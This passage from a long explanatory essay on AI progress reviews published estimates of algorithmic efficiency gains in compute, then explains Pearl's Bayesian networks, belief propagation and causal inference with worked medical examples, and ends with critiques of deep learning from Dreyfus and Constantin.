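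Hernandez and Brown compare this 44-fold saving with the 11-fold gain that Moore's law would have given over the same seven years. The 44 measures the reduction in the number of operations a network needs, which doesn't depend on the chip's speed. The 11 measures how much cheaper each operation would have become. The two gains therefore multiply, as OpenAI pointed out when it announced the result, and the cost of matching AlexNet would have fallen about 480-fold.

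The exact figure depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments during training, and this alone often raised a newer network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

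The choice of target can matter much more. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to have saved little, but it might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or never reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate this with their estimates for ImageNet, in which the compute needed to get 60 per cent of first guesses right halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to get 88 per cent right halved about every 20 days.

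Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate for a harder ImageNet target, where the compute needed halved every 17 months. But translation improved much faster. In 2017, the transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.

### Fitting a formula to many models

The other way uses models at every level of performance. Researchers collect each model's score, training compute and release date, then fit a formula such as this one:

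C = k ln F + g t + c

C is the model's capability score, F is its training compute, t is its release date in years, and ln is the natural logarithm. The parameter k is how much the score rises when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) and the methods stay the same. Algorithmic progress in this formula is g, how much the score rises each year at constant compute. The constant c only sets the starting level.

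To convert g into a saving in compute, suppose that two models have the same score and that the second came out a year later. The extra year adds g to the second model's score, so its smaller compute must take away exactly g. That means k ln(F₁/F₂) = g, or

F₁/F₂ = e^(g/k)

If k is 2 points and g is 3 points, the later model needs e^1.5, or about 4.5, times less compute.

Researchers can't observe g directly, so they calculate it as the improvement that remains after the formula accounts for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the part of growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. Both measures have the same problem, because they also include anything else that improved over the period, such as the quality of the training data in the case of g.

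Erdil and Besiroglu applied a more elaborate formula, with a separate term for the number of training images, to more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate was 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest it was longer because AlexNet's accuracy is a fairly easy target, and because retraining the old networks with modern software may have made them look better than they were.

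They also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to the improvement from one model to another. The answer depends on the order in which the changes are made, because better methods may, for instance, add more accuracy to a large network than to a small one. They therefore averaged each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. Algorithms account for 65 per cent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a network from 2015, but only 42 per cent of the improvement from AlexNet to a much larger network from 2022. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* rounds the overall result to 45 per cent each for algorithms and compute, and 10 per cent for data.

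*Algorithmic progress in language models* did something similar with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and lets the model's weights and data go further each year:

L = A/(N e^(at))^α + B/(D e^(bt))^β

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The new parameters a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of weights and the effective amount of data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. At the fitted rates, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best-fitting versions of the formula, out of about 90, gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but a wider interval.

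Even this study finds that compute contributed more than algorithms. Its estimates imply that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Its Shapley values attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scaling and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction in the compute needed.

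### Estimates since 2025

Old benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Results from models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark show how much harder the newer one is. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

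To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes trained with the same recipe within each of three Meta families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. The most capable models gained another 0.297 a year that the growth in compute did not explain, so the yearly saving is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. But this estimate relies on only 12 models and varies a lot by family. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold saving, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. When Ho and colleagues estimated k and g together from a larger set of models, they also got about twentyfold.

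The highest published estimates come from the direct method. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that level with record-low compute. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most put the fall at 57-fold a year.

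Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. This may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know that the level is possible and can train their models on the first model's answers. In Scher's example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, which corresponds to roughly a 40-fold saving a year. But the newer model wrote much longer reasoning before answering, so it took more compute to run, which offset some of the saving in training.

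Others have made rougher guesses. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a rate of about fourfold a year (quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). Anson Ho, who worked on two of the studies above, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho adds that this guess might change from day to day.

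| Estimate | What it covers | Saving in compute per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Amodei's guess | Progress as of 2025 | 4× | None |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
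| Anson Ho's guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–200×, around an overall guess of 20× |

These differences greatly affect how much credit algorithms get. With training compute growing about fivefold a year, algorithms that cut the compute needed threefold a year account for about 40 per cent of the growth in effective compute, measured in powers of ten. At tenfold they account for nearly 60 per cent, and at 60-fold over 70 per cent. If training runs are now growing more slowly, as McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models suggests, algorithms' share is higher still.

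### Why the estimates spread so widely

The main reason is a shortage of data. An estimate needs a model's training compute, score and date, but the leading laboratories rarely publish the compute. With so few models, one unusual case can greatly distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that month of progress to a year gives a saving of 5¹², or over 200 million-fold. Scher's lines for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

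One reader of Scher's post suspected that two models with unusually high compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were inflating the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the objection. The exact number is unreliable, but these two models don't explain why it is so high.

Tuning for popular benchmarks could also inflate the estimates, so Ho and colleagues compared scores on benchmarks that the laboratories publicise with scores on ones they don't. Models did slightly better on the publicised ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

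Most compute figures also leave out post-training. Scher thinks post-training was under a tenth of total compute for most of the models in the data, so the omission may not have mattered much for them. It matters more for a model like Grok 4, which had a lot of post-training. The score includes the abilities gained from post-training, but the compute figure omits part of the compute that produced them, so the method looks more efficient than it was.

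The most serious criticism is that the formulas assume all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the estimates in either direction. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they need less to stay ahead, their models do nearly as well as models trained on far more data. The formula then underestimates the effect of larger datasets and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If laboratories with better methods tend to use more data, the error goes the other way.

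The errors can be large. Whitfill simulated a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The formula estimated 16.5 per cent when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the real estimates are too high. In experiments that vary the amount of data and hold the method fixed, β, the exponent for data in the scaling law, is about 0.37. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated only about 0.04. Since the formula divides by β to get the rate of progress, Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the study overstated that rate about ninefold. Correcting for this would reduce the estimated saving from 2.7-fold a year to about 12 per cent. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data. Anson Ho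 nevertheless calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of Ho's own work.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) accounts for differences between developers and finds that some needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Improvements that all developers shared were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period it covers, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. It concludes that compute was the main driver of progress at the frontier and that better methods mattered most below it. This counts against the view that algorithms have contributed as much as machines, but it fits Scher's finding that developers catch up very quickly.

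Comparing individual models also supports the case for fast progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. From that comparison, Ho calculates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell two- to fivefold a year.

Prices provide a check that doesn't involve training compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of running models at a given level of performance. They used only open models, to exclude the effect of changing profit margins, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is close to the rate for pretraining. Running a model differs from training one, so the agreement could be partly luck, but it makes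 a rate of only 12 per cent a year hard to believe.

A rate of several-fold a year therefore seems likely, though the evidence can't settle whether it is three or twenty.

### Advances that an efficiency number misses

Efficiency studies can only measure progress after some model has reached the performance level they track. Hernandez and Brown's measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the progress needed to reach AlexNet's level. They suggest that enlarging DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 or more times the compute AlphaGo used. Nobody ran that experiment, so no estimate includes the saving.

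Two important post-training methods are also mostly missing. The first is learning from human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This training did little to improve the model's prediction of ordinary text, so a study based on pretraining loss would have missed nearly all of the gain.

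The second is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this to one of its models in 2025, without showing it any worked solutions at that stage. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 16 to 71 per cent. The training used a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining. Nobody knows whether more pretraining could have produced the same improvement, or how much it would have taken.

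Researchers have tried to convert such gains into compute anyway. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, one estimate is that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times the compute, and single post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. These figures depend heavily on the task, since a model trained on mathematics may be no better at writing a letter.

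Such methods are the best evidence that the field has done more than make old methods more efficient, because they gave models skills that pretraining alone had brought out poorly. But Ho thinks both would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A model has to produce a correct solution occasionally before a checker has anything to reward.

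## The view that the deeper advances are probabilistic graphical models and causal methods

Figures for compute saved always compare two methods that can do the same task, so they don't measure advances that make new tasks possible. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has worked mostly on tasks that earlier methods could not feasibly do. In the 1980s he found a practical way for programs to reason from uncertain evidence, and since the 1990s he has studied how to predict the effect of an action that nobody has taken. People who share his outlook think such advances are the deepest in AI. They argue that faster machines alone would not have produced them, because the field lacked the mathematics.

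Their first example is diagnosis. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl recalls that researchers in the early 1980s wanted programs to replace doctors and mineral prospectors, but that standard probability calculations took exponential time and memory. A program that considers 40 yes-or-no findings needs a probability for each of about a trillion combinations, and each additional finding doubles that number. If memory doubled every two years, the program could handle only one more finding in that time.

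### Bayesian networks

Pearl's solution was the Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. The program stores only the probability of each variable given the variables with arrows into it.

Take Quanta Magazine's example of a patient who has returned from Africa with a fever and body aches. Let M stand for malaria, F for fever and A for aches. If malaria affects both symptoms and the symptoms are otherwise unrelated, then arrows run from M to F and from M to A, and the probability of any combination is

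P(M, F, A) = P(M) × P(F | M) × P(A | M)

The vertical bar means "given". A full table for three yes-or-no variables has eight entries, but we need only seven because the eight add up to 1. The network needs only five numbers: one for malaria, and two for each symptom (one for people with malaria and one for those without). With 20 symptoms, the full table needs 2,097,151 numbers and the network needs 41.

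Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of such travellers have malaria. Fever occurs in 95 per cent of people with malaria and 10 per cent of the others, and aches occur in 80 per cent and 20 per cent. For a patient with both symptoms, we compare two products:

malaria: 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.0152

no malaria: 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0196

The probability of malaria is 0.0152 / (0.0152 + 0.0196), or about 44 per cent. With fever as the only evidence it would be 16 per cent.

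This answer depends heavily on the missing arrow between fever and aches. Flu causes both, so they often occur together in people without malaria. If 8 per cent of those people had both symptoms, instead of the 2 per cent that the network implies, the probability of malaria would stay at 16 per cent, and the doctor would learn nothing from the aches. Adding flu to the graph would fix this. An expert can see and correct the graph's assumptions, which is harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

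### Belief propagation

Adding up every combination in a large network would again require an exponential amount of computation. *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (Pearl, 1982) described the method now called belief propagation, which avoids this when the network is a tree, meaning that only one route joins any two variables.

For each link, the program calculates a short list of numbers called a message. A message from a symptom to its cause has one number for each possible value of the cause. Each number is the probability of the evidence if the cause had that value. In the malaria example, the message from fever is 0.95 and 0.10, and the message from aches is 0.80 and 0.20. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities, 0.02 and 0.98, gives the two products above.

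Messages can also pass through variables that nobody has observed. Suppose the only evidence is a thermometer, which reads high for 90 per cent of people with a fever and 5 per cent of people without one. The program adds up the two possibilities for fever:

malaria: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.86

no malaria: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135

These two numbers summarise everything on that branch, however many variables it contains. The total work therefore grows in proportion to the number of links.

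The answers are exact on a tree because each piece of evidence reaches a variable by only one route, so the program counts it once. Evidence from separate branches is also independent once we fix the value of the variable where they meet, so the program can correctly multiply the messages. Adding flu to the example means the graph is no longer a tree, because flu and malaria both have arrows to fever and aches, and these four links form a loop. A message about malaria can now travel through flu and return to malaria, where the program counts it again as if it were new evidence.

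Merging variables into clusters until the clusters form a tree makes the calculation exact again, but a cluster of k yes-or-no variables needs a table with 2ᵏ entries, one for each combination. A model of a small image might have a 100-by-100 grid of such variables, each linked to its neighbours. At least one cluster must then contain 101 or more variables, so its table would have over 10³⁰ entries.

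There is probably no fast method for computing exact probabilities in every Bayesian network. We can turn any logic puzzle into a Bayesian network by treating each unknown as a coin toss and adding a final variable that is true only if every condition holds. The puzzle has a solution exactly when this variable has a nonzero probability of being true. A fast exact method would solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. So researchers usually approximate, either by random sampling or by running belief propagation on a graph with loops.

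### From seeing to doing

The arrows in a Bayesian network need not represent causes. With suitable probabilities, an arrow from fever to malaria fits data on the two variables just as well as an arrow from malaria to fever. Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher, recalls in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that graphical models became standard in the field while most researchers avoided presenting them as causal. Pearl, by contrast, left work on uncertainty to study cause and effect.

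Pearl's main tool is the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it by four parts: background variables that the model leaves unexplained, variables that it explains, an equation that gives each explained variable's value from its causes, and probabilities for the background variables. To represent an action, we replace the equation for the variable we act on with a fixed value. Pearl writes this as do(X = x).

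A barometer illustrates the difference between seeing and doing. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. In symbols, P(storm | low reading) is high, while P(storm | do(low reading)) is no higher than usual.

Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical case in which the same difference could cost lives. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Their probabilities give these results for 10,000 patients:

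| | Treated | Treated and survived | Untreated | Untreated and survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant (2,500) | 2,150 | 2,150 | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant (7,500) | 750 | 0 | 6,750 | 2,025 |
| Everyone | 2,900 | 2,150 (74%) | 7,100 | 2,270 (32%) |

Treated patients survive more than twice as often as untreated ones. But if health officials gave everyone the drug, only the resistant quarter would survive. This is confounding: resistance affects both who gets the drug and who survives. The adjustment formula corrects for it by working out survival within each group, then weighting the groups by their share of the whole population. With R for resistance, it is

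P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σᵣ P(Y | X = x, R = r) × P(R = r)

drug for everyone: 1.00 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25

drug for no one: 0.70 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.40

So the drug lowers average survival by 15 percentage points. The simple comparison goes wrong because resistant patients make up 74 per cent of the people who took the drug but only 25 per cent of the population.

Statisticians adjusted for confounders long before Pearl. He added the back-door criterion, a test that uses the graph to find which variables are enough to adjust for. The test is useful here because a hospital might be unable to measure resistance. Resistance affects prescriptions only through blood pressure, so adjusting for blood pressure is enough. About 24 per cent of patients have high blood pressure. With the drug, all of them survive, as do 1.6 per cent of the other patients, so the adjusted survival rate is 1.00 × 0.2375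 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25, as before. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.40. Adjusting for every available variable would be a mistake, because adjusting for a consequence of both the drug and survival can create an association where there is no effect.

If no set of measured variables passes the test, Pearl's do-calculus sometimes provides another way to estimate an action's effect. Its three rules specify when the graph allows us to ignore an observation, treat an action as an observation, or ignore an action. Applying the rules repeatedly may turn an expression containing "do" into one we can estimate from observational data. Researchers later proved the rules complete, which means that if they can't produce such an expression, no other method can from the same graph alone.

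### The three levels and the causal hierarchy theorem

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association covers what one observation implies about another, such as what a symptom implies about a disease. Intervention covers the effects of actions, such as whether an aspirin would cure a headache. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

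The full model also determines counterfactuals in the drug example. Of the 4,830 untreated patients who died, 105 were resistant, so the drug would have saved about 2 per cent. Of the 2,270 untreated patients who survived, 89 per cent would have died if they had taken it. No trial can check these figures directly, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug. The figures also show that the doctors chose patients well, since overall survival under their prescriptions was 44 per cent, higher than if they had treated everyone or no one.

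Bareinboim and colleagues proved, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that data from one level are almost never enough to answer the questions at a higher level. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two towns have identical medical records. In each town, half the patients took a treatment, half recovered, and the treated did no better than the untreated.

In the first town, one coin toss decided who took the treatment and another decided who recovered, so the treatment had no effect. In the second, a patient took the treatment only if two coins landed the same way, and recovered if the first was heads. Patients who tossed tails and then heads would have recovered with the treatment, but none of them took it. If everybody took the treatment, half would recover in the first town and three quarters in the second. Nobody could distinguish the towns by analysing the records, however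 large the data set.

"Almost never" here means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of the exceptions. Bareinboim and colleagues add that more computing time, memory or data from the lower level would not help. This is a problem for the view that AGI needs only more resources. Although more compute always lowers the loss a little on a scaling curve, no amount of it will distinguish the two towns.

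The theorem applies only to a learner who has lower-level data and no other knowledge, and Bareinboim and colleagues say that it does not rule out causal inference. An experiment in the second town would reveal the benefit, and so would a reliable account of how patients came to take the treatment, which is the kind of knowledge a causal graph records. People face the same limit and overcome it by trying things and learning from others. Whether the theorem restricts an AI system therefore depends on what its training data contain.

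### Pearl's criticism of deep learning

In 2018 Pearl thought nearly all machine learning, including deep learning, was restricted to finding associations in data. He told Quanta Magazine that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". This was partly praise, since he had not expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. But he argued that a cleverer measure of fit would not take a system beyond association as long as the system only optimised some property of the data it had observed.

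Pearl proposed that a person supply a question and a causal graph, and that a program work out which formula, if any, answers the question from the available data. Deep learning would then estimate the quantities in the formula, a task he thought it excelled at. In the drug example, the graph shows that the analysis should adjust for blood pressure, and a neural network could estimate survival rates if there were hundreds of relevant measurements instead of one. But he concluded that human-level AI could not come from learning machines that lacked a model of reality.

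He compared the two approaches to ancient astronomy. The Babylonians predicted events in the sky more accurately than the Greeks, but the Greeks had physical models, even if fanciful ones, and it was a Greek, Eratosthenes, who thought of measuring the size of the Earth. If getting closer to AGI means having fewer conceptual problems left to solve, a working theory of cause and effect counts as progress.

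The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. Obesity illustrates a common version of this worry. Pearl lists the health-care costs due to obesity among the questions that causal models address, but people can lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, which affect health very differently. The effect of "do(not obese)" is therefore unclear until someone specifies how the weight is lost. Gelman does agree with Pearl that qualitative models of what causes what serve a different purpose from quantitative models of how large the effects are.

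### Probabilistic programs

A fixed graph is awkward when we don't know how many things it must describe, such as the people in a crowd or the aircraft behind a set of radar blips. Josh Tenenbaum at MIT, Stuart Russell at Berkeley and others have pursued a more flexible approach called probabilistic programming. The researcher writes a program that uses random choices to simulate how the data might have come about. A general inference engine then works backwards to find which choices probably produced the observed data.

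Programs can also express general rules briefly. Russell's example is chess, whose rules take about one page in a logic that can refer to "any pawn" or "any square", but about 100,000 pages in one where each case must be written separately. On this view, much of intelligence consists of finding such compact descriptions of the world.

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested the approach on handwriting in 2015. Their program represented each letter as a series of pen strokes. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar letter, it had to pick out another drawing of that letter from 20 candidates. It was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 8 per cent for the best neural network they tried. This is impressive from so little data, but the researchers had built in the idea of strokes and had trained the program on recordings of people drawing.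 Nobody has found an equally simple way to describe how an arbitrary photograph is produced.

### What these methods achieved

Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. According to *Artificial intelligence pioneer wins A.M. Turing Award* (2012), the award's organisers called his work the standard method for handling uncertainty in computer systems, with uses from medical diagnosis and genetic counselling to gene-expression data. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson, who did AI research around the time Pearl's 1988 book came out, called the book "such a big advance".

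One early success was Pathfinder, a program that David Heckerman and colleagues built to diagnose lymph node diseases. Russell and his colleagues later built a probabilistic model for detecting secret nuclear tests. It infers which earthquakes and explosions could have produced the signals at seismic stations around the world. In tests, it missed far fewer events than the automatic system then in use.

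Belief propagation is probably most widely used in error correction. Wi-Fi and 5G use codes that add redundant bits to a message, so the receiver can work out the original when noise has corrupted some of it. The decoder treats each bit as an uncertain variable and runs a form of belief propagation. The graph connecting these variables has loops, so the method is approximate, but it comes close to the theoretical limit on how much data a noisy channel can carry.

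Causal methods have had most of their influence outside AI, in medicine, economics and the social sciences. Pearl is only partly responsible for this. *Causal Inference* (2025) compares three foundational frameworks. Many economists and medical researchers prefer the one based on "potential outcomes", which Jerzy Neyman began and Donald Rubin developed. It defines a treatment's effect by comparing what would happen to the same person with and without the treatment, and it doesn't need a graph. There is therefore a strong case that causal methods advanced understanding, but few of their practical successes were steps toward a general-purpose machine.

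### Why it did not become the main road

The people who built these systems usually had to supply the structure by hand. For Pathfinder, an expert spent about 40 hours estimating 14,000 probabilities, after spending nearly as long specifying the graph. Programs can search for a graph automatically, but ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. Photographs are harder still, because these methods start from a list of meaningful variables and a photograph doesn't provide one. It consists of perhaps 150,000 numbers for colour and brightness, none of which represents a useful variable such as "dog" or "shadow".

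Speech recognition shows the weak point of graphical models unusually clearly. For decades the best systems used hidden Markov models, which are chain-shaped graphical models in which each hidden state stands for a piece of a speech sound and depends on the state before it. Inference on a chain is exact and fast, but engineers used fairly simple statistical formulas to link the hidden states to the raw sound, and this link was the problem. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft kept the chain and used a deep neural network for the link. Errors on recorded telephone conversations fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent of words. The gain came from better perception, and the reasoning part of the system had already been good enough.

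Computer vision went through a similar change. Some of the best object detectors before 2012 described an object as a tree of connected parts, so that a program could find the best arrangement exactly. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues reported that their neural network scored 53.7 on a standard detection test, against 33.4 for the part-based method. The network had also learned from over a million extra labelled photographs, so the gap was not due to the methods alone, though being able to use that much data was one of the network's main advantages.

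Supporters of graphical models can reasonably attribute some of this to hardware. The usual sampling methods update one variable or a small group at a time, and each step depends on the last, so most of a graphics processor sits idle. Better hardware has already helped error-correcting codes. Around 1960, Robert Gallager invented the codes that Wi-Fi and 5G now use, along with their decoding method, but the computers of the time could hardly run it, and engineers largely neglected the codes until the 1990s. Engineers now build special circuits for the decoding. Perhaps other kinds of inference would look better if companies had spent as much on chips for them.

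But faster chips could not have solved the whole problem. The work of exact inference grows exponentially with cluster size, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more yes-or-no variables in a cluster. The 10²⁰-fold growth in training compute since the perceptron would add about 66. More speed also would not have supplied the variables that a graph needs. Hardware probably held back approximate inference, but learning from raw data was held back by the lack of a good method.

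Deep learning later filled part of that gap, and it still uses some of the older ideas from probabilistic modelling. In 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder, in which one neural network learns to estimate the hidden causes of an image and another learns to produce the image from them. The first network replaces a slow search for each new image's hidden causes with a single quick calculation. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are also graphical models. Their variables form a long chain from noise to picture, and a neural network provides the probabilities at each link.

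### From ChatGPT to 2026

Pearl revised his argument in response to language models. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* whether AI was still stuck at the first level, he answered that the old restrictions "do not hold anymore", because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. A report of a clinical trial, for example, states what happened when doctors assigned a treatment. A model trained on such reports has data from the second level, even though it learns by predicting words.

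This is a large concession, since it removes the mathematical barrier for the kind of system most people now have in mind when they discuss AGI. It does not establish that language models reason well about causes. Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from his own book, in which two soldiers fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal, and the question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held back. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly explained that the second soldier's shot would have been enough to kill him. Pearl was impressed, but thought the program was drawing on text it had seen and had no causal model of its own. He expected that a problem about inoculations with the same structure would require prompting from scratch.

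Pearl also placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A program that plays chess does intervene and learns which moves lead to wins. But he argued that without a causal model, it cannot infer the effect of a move it has never tried, or use what it knows about two actions to predict the result of doing both. That seems too strong for neural networks in general, since they often generalise to positions they have not seen. How far they generalise outside games is an empirical matter, and researchers have since tested them on many kinds of causal question.

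*A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, by Yang and Bareinboim (November 2025), describes new graphical models for questions that fall between interventions and full counterfactuals. The models build on the discovery that experiments can answer some counterfactual questions. In the drug example, researchers could record what each doctor intended to prescribe, then toss a coin to decide what the patient actually received. Among patients whose doctors intended to prescribe the drug, 74 per cent would survive with it and 60 per cent without it. An ordinary trial that ignored the doctors' intentions would find only that the drug was harmful on average.

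Others have tried to combine the two traditions. In 2023 Lionel Wong, Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed having a language model translate a problem from ordinary English into a probabilistic program, which an inference engine would then run. This addresses the old complaint that people had to build every model by hand. It also comes close to the second stage that Pearl forecast in 2018, in which machines propose models of the world and then check them against evidence. But the engine relies on the program it receives, so a wrong assumption in the translation still leads to a wrong answer.

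Elias Bareinboim argued for causal AI in an invited talk, *Towards Causal Artificial Intelligence* (2026), at a July 2026 workshop on planning with language models. Pearl told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had slowed progress toward general AI by drawing resources away from better approaches, and in January 2026 he discussed with the podcaster Sam Harris why language models would not lead to AGI (*AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, 2026). But in 2023 he called causal reasoning "one little corner" and said that AGI would also need language and vision, the two areas where deep learning has achieved the most.

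## The view that deep learning lacks a piece that general intelligence needs

Pearl proposes something specific that deep learning lacks. Other critics name different things, and some are more confident that an idea is missing than about what it is. If these critics are right, a laboratory could have a million times more compute and algorithms that use it far more efficiently, and still be no closer to AGI.

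The best-known analogy for this view comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first person to climb a tree had made progress toward reaching the moon.

Hubert Dreyfus thought AI had already gone as far as its approach could take it. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a program he had helped to write lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and had mostly learned that grammar and meaning were more complicated than anyone had expected.

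Dreyfus used chess to explain the problem. A human player first notices something interesting on the board, such as an undefended rook, and only then works through the possible moves. Dreyfus called these steps "zeroing in" and "counting out", and thought that digital computers could only count out. He concluded that they could not understand ordinary language or recognise distorted patterns at all, that chess and Go were mostly beyond them, and that AI would eventually need a different sort of machine.

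Digital computers now do all of these things. Deep Blue won at chess mainly by counting out, the method Dreyfus had expected to fail. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network to pick out promising moves and a search to work through them. Dreyfus had seen that Go takes something besides counting out, but he was wrong that a digital computer couldn't do it.

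Dreyfus's comparison to climbing a tree still holds despite these mistakes. A climber makes steady progress until reaching the top, so rising scores can't rule out that deep learning lacks something general intelligence needs. But Dreyfus's evidence for a gap was that the field had stalled, which is plainly untrue of AI in 2026, so a critic making the argument today has to say what is missing.

### An argument from "all" and "some"

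Sarah Constantin, a mathematician by training, did this in the 2017 essay *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*. She doubted that bigger versions of existing networks would become generally intelligent. If AGI arrived within a century, she expected it to follow a conceptual breakthrough comparable to backpropagation. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People reason with "all" and "some". If all men are mortal, we can conclude that Socrates is mortal without waiting to see.
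2. To do this, we need concepts that stay the same when the raw data change.
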